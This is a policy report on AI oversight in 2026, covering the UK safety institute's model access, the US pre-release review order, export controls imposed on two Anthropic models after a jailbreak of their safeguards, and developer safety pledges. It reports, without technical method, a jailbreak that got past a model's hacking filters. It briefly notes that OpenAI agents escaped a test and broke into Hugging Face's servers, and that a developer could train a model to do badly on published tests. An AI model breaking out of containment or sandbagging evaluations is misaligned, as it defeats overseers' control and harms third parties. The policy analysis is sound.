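Cavanaugh and Camilleri count institutes like Britain's in ten other countries, including France and Japan, often set up with British help. Governments agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to link such institutes in an international network, and the British, American and Singaporean institutes led its first joint test that November. Several teams tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for general knowledge, invented answers and performance in different languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results, so one government can't rely on another's findings unless both know how the tests were done.

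Membership of the network gives an institute no right to see an unreleased model. The network's first test was about testing methods and used a Llama model that anyone could already download, so it needed no developer's permission. The British and American institutes could jointly test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release because Anthropic was cooperating with both.

The members can still share what they learn. On 13 October 2026, the day after Narayan's announcement, the British and Canadian governments renewed a partnership between their institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits them to regular exchanges about capabilities, risks and testing methods. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and will share sensitive reports through Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States. Canada might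 then learn about a dangerous model that only AISI had been able to test. But AISI can't pass on findings about a model it has never received, so an interruption like the one in September would affect Canada too.

### Should AISI have the power to demand models?

Proposals to give AISI legal backing predate the dispute. Before winning the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, and that November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, spoke of making the voluntary testing agreements legally binding. Two years later AISI still had no power to compel access, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted that only legislation could change that. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a bill that went much further. Under the bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted, nobody in Britain could develop superintelligent AI, and the government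 would have to track and limit systems that might lead to it. By October, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

The case for requiring access by law is that a developer could no longer withhold its next model because it disliked one of AISI's findings. A law could also set terms that the Google DeepMind memorandum leaves open, such as how early AISI gets a model, whether it gets a version without safeguards and what it may publish.

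If Parliament had required developers by September to submit each frontier model to AISI two weeks before offering it to British customers, the law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations. A broader law would be hard to enforce against a company whose staff and computers are mostly abroad. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic would have had to choose between giving AISI the model and delaying its British launch. Since the White House had only made a request, the company could have cited its legal duty in Britain and asked Washington to give way. If Washington had issued a binding export order instead, Anthropic could not have obeyed both governments and launched in Britain on time.

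A British law would therefore work better against a reluctant company than against a determined American government. Its main sanction would be to keep a model off the British market, which would also deprive British users of it. Britain has more power over Google DeepMind, which is based in London, although its parent company is American.

Supporters of voluntary access can point to what AISI has already obtained through it, such as the prototype and weekly meetings that OpenAI gave its testers. Parliament could order a company to hand over a model, but it would struggle to make the company's engineers speak candidly about which part of the system worried them. A company under compulsion might supply only what its lawyers said the law required. AISI also recruits from the industry and publishes research with it, and both might become harder if AISI became an enforcer.

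This argument is weaker than it looks, because a legal minimum doesn't prevent a company from offering more. Google DeepMind would still want joint research, and OpenAI would still want to hear about flaws before criminals found them. Goodwill led to deep cooperation with OpenAI, but in September it did not get AISI even basic access to Mythos 5.1. A short law could guarantee basic access to models on sale in Britain and leave prototypes, weekly meetings and research to voluntary agreements. After the July incident, the law should also give AISI duties, such as reporting accidents promptly and having serious ones independently investigated. Developers could fairly object if the state could demand their most dangerous models without being accountable for how it tested them.

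Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose making AISI less dependent on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of assurance firms, companies that check AI systems for others, and to help set the standard for those that check systems in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service could then certify the firms that met it. AISI would also do more research on problems such as how to trace the actions of AI agents. Its testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes already use, gives it a good start. Most of this work could continue even if Washington blocked early access again, but the government would not learn from it what an unreleased model can do, because assurance firms have no more power than AISI to demand one.

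## The US voluntary review before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, three months before the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI. The order was a response to Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April. Most of it concerns cyber defence, and it told agencies to strengthen their own systems. Section 3 sets up the review of unreleased models, which is meant to give American agencies an early look at some of them.

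### What section 3 provides

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the lead to three departments: the Treasury, the Department of War (the Defense Department) through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cyber defence agency. They must consult the Commerce Department, but it does not lead, even though CAISI, which is part of Commerce, has testing agreements with developers.

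Under clause (a), the departments build a classified benchmarking process to test how well a model can hack. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting other officials. Only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define "covered frontier model". The threshold is also secret, so a developer cannot tell from any published text whether its next model is covered.

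It can ask, though. Clause (b) calls for a voluntary framework, designed "with AI developers", that would let a developer do three things:

1. find out from the government whether a model still under development is covered
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property
3. work with the government to select "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early

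A model that finds security holes is most useful to defenders if they get it before attackers do. The order does not list the partners or set criteria for choosing them, but section 2 mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that might need covered models. The choice of partners is the only decision in section 3 that government and developer share, so it is the section's only real co-governance. The order has no procedure for settling disagreements, for example if a developer wants to include a bank and officials object.

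Clause (c) bars anyone from reading "this section" (section 3) as authority for compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. It does not remove officials' powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the administration's actions a "stark contradiction" of the order. They did contradict the order's tone, but clause (c) contains no commitment that the government would leave releases alone.

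Under Section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the government. If an official leaked a developer's secrets, the company would have to seek a remedy under another law.

### When the 30 days run

In the order, the 30 days come before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", and the Congressional Research Service reads it that way too. Many accounts get this timing wrong. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) and other press reports describe developers submitting models before their public release.

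Take the invented developer Corvane again, and suppose it has built a covered model and plans these dates:

- 1 March 2027: the government gets access.
- 31 March: forty banks and utilities, the trusted partners, get access.
- 30 June: Corvane puts the model on sale to everyone.

The government's 30 days run from 1 March to 31 March, so officials first see the model four months before the public does. On the common misreading, they would first see it on 31 May, after the banks and utilities had been using it for two months, and would have had no chance to examine it before it left the company.

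The words "up to" make 30 days a maximum, with no minimum, so Corvane could hand the model over on 30 March, give officials one day with it and still comply. The order also does not provide for a second review between 31 March and 30 June. If a utility discovered something alarming in April, section 3 would not require Corvane to show the model to the government again.

If Corvane had no trusted partners and sold the model to everyone at once, the clause would give no date to count from. The sensible reading would then be 30 days before the public launch, which matches the press accounts. Officials may also have changed the timing when they wrote the detailed framework, since reports of its contents give the timing only as 30 days before "release".

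### The draft that Trump dropped

Trump had planned to sign a stronger order on 21 May, but cancelled the ceremony that day. According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, the draft required a 90-day review, gave the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models, and made companies building powerful models report to it. The signed order has a voluntary review window of at most 30 days and doesn't require developers to report.

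Developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months, so a 90-day wait could have been longer than the gap between models. Companies objected that compulsory testing would slow them down, help Chinese competitors that faced no such rule, and set a precedent for government control of releases. Trump said he worried that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". The Next Web attributes the change to a pro-industry faction in the White House.

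That explanation fits what Trump said, but it comes from press reporting, as do the 90 days and the word "mandatory". More than 60 of Trump's allies had wanted the opposite. On 18 May they urged him to have AI systems vetted before release and complained of "unelected elites" experimenting on the public, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials were soon working on a new text. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes a government list of withheld documents and mentions a seven-page draft dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled ceremony.

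### The August framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to write the framework. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an unnamed White House official told reporters two days later that they had finished on time, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that those three companies and Meta had yet to see the details. Both reports could be right if the companies had commented on an earlier version.

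On 4 August, staff from the Office of the National Cyber Director went through the framework with more than ten companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The order made the benchmarks secret, but it did not require the framework to be either kept secret or published.

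Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the private framework applied to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that presented a national security risk, and that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition. Officials wanted to review versions as close to launch-ready as possible. A mix of officials would run the review, with no single agency in charge, in high-security environments with detailed access logs.

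One reported term would limit employees' access to a model during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's staff, which would make it a rare restriction on how a company uses an unreleased model internally. It could equally mean government employees, because the order requires protection against insider risk when the government receives a model. Only the text could settle which reading is right.

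The framework also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), published the day after the meeting. This gap is strange because a check before release matters more for open models. A developer can withdraw a closed model from its servers, but nobody can recall an open one once people have copied it. Testing an open model after release, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models, comes too late to keep it from attackers.

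Many small and open-source developers were unhappy with the exemption, even though it spares them a review that their larger competitors face. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration had mostly excluded them from its discussions, and that some could not tell whether they were allowed to submit a model. They feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models. A hospital choosing between two products might well pick the one the government had examined, even if the other was just as safe and its developer had never been invited. Stan (2026) makes a similar complaint about who had seen the rules in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

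The public also does not know who the trusted partners are, or whether a foreign government can be one. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed sharing with foreign governments as an unknown in mid-October. The answer would help explain the dispute over AISI. If AISI can be a trusted partner, asking developers to let American agencies go first followed the sequence set out in the order. If it cannot, the White House was using the review to control something the order never mentions.

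### The dispute over secrecy

The White House has not publicly explained why it keeps the framework private. A White House official said only that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". There are still good reasons to keep parts of the review secret. If the government published its hacking tests, a developer could train a model to do badly on them, or stop just short of the threshold. Thieves could use a list of trusted partners to work out where to steal a powerful hacking tool that nobody else had yet. Developers will not hand over an unreleased model unless they trust the government to protect their trade secrets.

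Most of these reasons apply to the tests and the models, though, while critics mainly want to see the programme's terms. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued four agencies on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets people request federal records. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the text of the framework, the names of participants and the criteria for access, but not for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It argues that without this information Congress can't oversee the programme, courts can't review decisions they can't identify, and a company left out can't learn why.

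The complaint compares the government's secrecy with the industry's own conduct. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and outside evaluators published their own analysis. Yet researchers working on that failure can't find out whether the government's review tests for it. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, likewise objected that a hidden framework would keep the public from seeing the reasoning behind its evaluations.

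Secrecy would also make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refusing its Democratic counterpart. Nobody has shown that this has happened. But early access to a strong model is valuable, and while the list and the criteria are both secret, a rejected applicant cannot show that officials treated it unfairly.

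On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions, but warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture. The worry is fair, because three leading developers had helped to revise the framework.

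Protect Democracy narrowed its request in September, but on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, 60 pages in all. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had struck the month before. The records include the framework itself, a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. According to Bot Mutiny, officials withheld it under three exemptions in the law:

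- Exemption 1, for classified information
- Exemption 3, for information that another statute protects
- Exemption 5, for privileged discussion within the government

Exemption 1 seems to conflict with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. Perhaps parts of it are classified, or officials classified it later. Exemption 5 seems a poor fit for a finished document that the government had discussed with more than ten companies. Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets, is not among those listed for the framework, which suggests that protecting developers' secrets was not the reason for withholding it.

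The government could publish the terms and keep the tests in a classified annex. Five Senate Democrats proposed this format in a letter on 3 August that also asked the administration to explain its standards and legal authority for restricting models (U.S. Senate, 2026). The annex could also list partners that hackers would target if their names were public. The public would still learn how officials choose partners, how long a review lasts and what a developer agrees to.

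### Outside assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes that would keep the review voluntary. The first concerns the director of the NSA, who both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, as the federation reads the order. The order is less clear, because it assigns the threshold to the director but the decision on a particular model to "the Federal Government". If the tests were badly designed, nobody independent would be able to notice.

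The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity. They do not depend on funding from the developers they would assess, so they would gain nothing from calling a model safe. Officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. The extra step would take up part of a 30-day window, but the federation considers the delay manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts.

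Those contracts are also the plan's weakness. A laboratory that depends on Defense Department money is a good choice for catching technical mistakes by the NSA, which is part of that department, but it is doubtful that the laboratory would resist political pressure from the department. Its findings would presumably also stay classified.

The second fix would help outsiders more. NIST, consulting the NSA and the civilian cyber defence agency, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on the function an organisation performs. A water utility could then see whether it qualified, and a reporter could ask why a company that plainly did not qualify had early access. Publishing the criteria would not reveal any test questions. However, it would not help a developer that disagreed with a finding about its model. The five senators raised that issue when they asked what notice, deadlines and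 appeals a company could expect.

### Pressure to take part

Critics on both the left and right think developers can no longer refuse the review. The Center for American Progress calls it voluntary "in name only". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" to Nolan. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026) cites the Georgetown University analyst Jessica Ji, who calls it a system of soft compliance in which a developer has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

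Their best evidence is the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which predates the framework. OpenAI had planned to launch the model for everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic. At the government's request, it began with a small group of trusted partners instead, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light", and the full launch followed the next day, 13 days late.

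Accounts of how OpenAI chose those first users differ. The company said it had shared their participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent a list. Gao reports that officials approved access case by case. If so, the government could veto each partner, which goes well beyond the collaboration the order describes.

OpenAI might have agreed even without Anthropic's example, since it had cooperated with government testers for almost two years. Meta was slow to submit its models, and no penalty for that has come to light. The pressure seems to depend on how dangerous officials think a particular model is, much as Ji argues. A developer with an ordinary model can probably decline the review, but one whose model alarms the NSA would risk the government turning to another law.

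That gamble may leave the developer worse off than an ordinary licensing system would. A licence normally comes with published standards, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. OpenAI received a request and then an approval. If the approval had never come, OpenAI would have had no published rule to hold the government to.

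## When the US government blocked two released models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two models the company had launched three days earlier. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the United States had used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

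### From launch to return

The two products launched on 9 June were versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving powerful models to cyber defenders. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had approved the release. If so, that approval did not stop the government from blocking both models three days after the launch.

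Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story relayed in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said that the White House asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. In it, he gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

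Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The order therefore covered a Canadian working in Chicago as well as a user in Toronto, so Anthropic could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses. It also had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out the further difficulty that many requests come from other companies' software, which passes them on for whoever is using it. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including some who might have helped to fix the problem.

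Americans therefore lost access to models that the order still allowed them to use. Even the National Security Agency was cut off from Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, raises the possibility that the complete shutdown also served a political purpose. It probably drew more protest than a partial shutdown would have, but Anthropic had only 90 minutes to act and no record of its users' nationalities.

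Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day at first, and over the next two weeks the company reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. On 26 June Lutnick let around 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. He also exempted their foreign employees, so Anthropic only had to check which organisation a user belonged to. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic brought Fable 5 back worldwide. Mythos 5 was still available only to approved organisations.

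### How dangerous was the bypass?

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, so its safety depended on those safeguards working. Sacks said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable.

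AISI had also found weaknesses. On launch day Xander Davies, who leads AISI's team that attacks models' safeguards, reported that the team had obtained harmful answers to single questions within a few hours. After two more days, its method sometimes worked for several steps of a hacking task. Officials who thought foreign hackers might soon do the same had a reason to act before debating the matter, and Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends the order on that ground.

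Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding". Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work, and that several weaker models found the same software flaws in Anthropic's tests. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, but every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Haiku 4.5. As a safety margin, Anthropic had set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it says the bypass let through only requests of that kind. No developer can make a model completely resistant to such tricks, so Anthropic argued that recalling models over a bypass this minor would halt new releases across the industry.

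Anthropic has the better argument about this particular bypass. It named the models it had compared, so the government or a competitor could repeat the tests. Lutnick's letter gave no technical details. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that even the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

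The government's broader worry is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic admits that someone will probably find a "universal" jailbreak one day, which would open up a range of hacking abilities at once. How much of that risk the public should bear in exchange for a useful product is a political judgement, and officials made it in about a day in June.

### A private letter with legal force

The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such a letter takes effect without the public notice and comment period that normally comes before a new rule. BIS has used the letters fairly often to stop chip companies selling to specific customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls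 Directive”* (2026). The letter to Anthropic was broader, covering every foreign person worldwide.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers Lutnick relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the government to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

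Anthropic had no hearing before the order took effect. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications, did not have to approve it either, Kessler told the House committee. The company could then apply for licences through a government website, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), but the order would last until BIS replaced or withdrew it. Suing would also have been difficult, because the 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. A challenger would mainly have to show that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

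Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that another part of section 4817 requires. They also asked what would end the restriction, who would decide, and whether Anthropic had been given the evidence and a chance to fix the problem first.

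### Would it have survived in court?

The main legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends questions and receives answers, but not the model's code or weights (the numbers that make it work). BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release.

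Mayer Brown also cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when the letter went out. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to bring remote access under the controls, which suggests that lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. The order's breadth was another weakness, because it used a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia to bar even a Canadian office worker.

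The government had arguments too. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a cyber weapon. Officials could also point to distillation, in which a developer copies some of a model's abilities by training its own model on that model's answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that export law doesn't treat sharing object code, the machine-readable form of a program, as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the original source code from it.

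The department would have had a strong legal case if it had controlled only the weights and the foreign employees who handle them. Its case for controlling ordinary users was much weaker. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "plausible", but he wrote that on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and he already doubted that remote use was an export.

No court decided the matter, so the department could send another developer the same letter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. It relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had used the doctrine in February to strike down the president's emergency tariffs (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).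 Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

### What Anthropic gave to end the block

Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the reported bypass more than 99% of the time. When the filter blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

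CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. It is separate from Anthropic, but it belongs to the department that had imposed the controls. CAISI's favourable verdict is publicly known only through Anthropic's account.

When the controls ended, Anthropic published four commitments to the government:

1. **Access.** For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, chosen agencies get expanded early access to the model and its safeguards. They can test both before broad release, and Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside them.
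2. **Information.** Anthropic will quickly investigate serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, tell officials about them, and share the new safeguards it builds in response. Officials will also see its reports on hackers and other threats before publication.
3. **Research.** Dedicated teams at Anthropic will work on priorities shared with the government, and the company will provide a significant amount of computing power for government tests and research.
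4. **Standards.** Anthropic will work with the government and competitors towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Much of what Anthropic committed to extended what it had done for almost two years, and none of the four commitments gives officials a veto over a release. But Lutnick had written on 26 June that Anthropic would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without explaining what he meant by "releases". Four days later he announced that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Executive Order 14409, then four weeks old, had disclaimed any system of mandatory approval.

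Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave attackers much more than existing tools do, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use, or was easy to find. Anthropic says the Amazon bypass would score close to zero on the first criterion. A shared scale would have given the two sides specific criteria to debate in June, although the companies writing it have an interest in keeping the scores low.

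### The effect on other developers

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6, described above, began on the day Mythos 5 partly returned. OpenAI called the limited start the best route to a wide release, but said it did not want government access reviews to become the long-term default. The staged release was much less disruptive than the order to Anthropic because no customer lost a service they were already using.

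Google, already one of CAISI's testing partners, worked with Anthropic on the jailbreak scale and with officials on the voluntary review.

At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler, an official in charge of export controls, replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary path. He thus publicly presented export controls as the penalty for staying out of a voluntary review. HSF Kramer advised companies that negotiation might get faster and better results than a lawsuit.

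### The Pentagon's blacklist

The government had already used its power as a customer against Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, under terms that banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department demanded the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it thought that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI.

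On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its limits on Claude. He said he would otherwise label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its contractors and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California notes the contradiction between treating Anthropic as a threat to national security and treating it as essential to national security.

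Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The department then applied the label under two different laws, which led to two lawsuits with opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and the contractor ban. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

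On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model could shut down during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The department can therefore keep Anthropic's products out of its own systems for now. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

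The lost contract was worth up to $200 million, a small sum for a company whose revenue was running above $47 billion a year by May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic says the label cost it billions in business with other customers. Even Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked, but the label went further and punished the company by telling contractors to avoid it altogether.

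Some observers suspected that the June order was part of the same campaign, and Hegseth publicly celebrated it. Nobody has shown that he influenced the Commerce Department, which settled within weeks while the Pentagon kept fighting. The two officials also made opposite demands of Anthropic, with Hegseth wanting fewer limits on what Claude would do for the military and Lutnick wanting stronger limits on what foreigners could do with Fable 5.

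### Negotiation or command?

The order of 12 June was a command, but the talks that followed involved real bargaining because the shutdown hurt both sides. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a company whose products the government could switch off (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government had cut off its own cyber defenders, angered allies and risked shaking confidence in American AI. The government settled for one new filter and a set of promises that Anthropic mostly liked already, and the company never conceded that the bypass was serious.

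But if the talks had failed, the order would have stayed in force, and Lutnick alone decided when Anthropic had done enough. Anthropic still decides when to launch, but the settlement left the department still able to reverse that decision with a letter. The agreement is voluntary but backed by the threat of another order, and it falls short of co-governance because the two sides never share the decision.

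Most regulators bargain with companies they could punish, so a background threat doesn't by itself make an agreement illegitimate. But those companies can usually find out beforehand what will bring a penalty and contest the penalty afterwards, whereas Anthropic couldn't be confident of doing either.

Days before the US government blocked two of Anthropic's models, Amodei had argued for a better version of the power it used. He wrote that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessment finds unacceptably risky. He limited the power to four dangers, which Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) lists as cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. *Echoes of Export Control Past* notes that the government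 could claim to have met part of his test, since it acted on a cyber risk reported by an outside company, Amazon. But Amazon is a weak example of an independent assessor because it invests in Anthropic, supplies it, and sells AI of its own.

Rasser calls the June episode a case of capture, because one company's private report led the government to shut down the models with no independent check of that report on the public record. He proposes an agency, built around CAISI, whose leaders would serve fixed terms. It would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim and could then impose a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency published a written finding within 30 days. A narrow jailbreak might require only a fix and some monitoring, and courts could review the agency's decision. By Rasser's count, CAISI has roughly 30 staff, so it would first need far more money.

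Such a system might not have brought Fable 5 back sooner. The June controls lasted 18 days, and under Rasser's limit a cautious agency could have taken 30. But Anthropic would have received written reasons and a deadline, and could have appealed to a judge.

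## Company pledges and outside auditors

The commitments Anthropic made to end the export controls are part of a series of promises from developers to governments. Companies have signed three broad safety pledges since 2023: one to the White House, one at a summit in Seoul and one with President Trump in September 2026. Under the newest pledge, each company is supposed to hire an external auditor to check whether its safety controls work.

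### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to have staff and outside experts attack their models in tests before release, to protect the models' weights from theft, to share information about risks, and to publish what their models could and could not do. The other four commitments covered rewards for people who report flaws, labels for AI-made audio and images, research on harms to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

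The pledges were loosely worded. A company could keep a promise to "invest in cybersecurity" by spending any amount on it. The commitments about particular models also applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and the others then on sale.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) graded all sixteen companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed rubric based on the eight promises. The average score was just over half, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven of the sixteen at zero.

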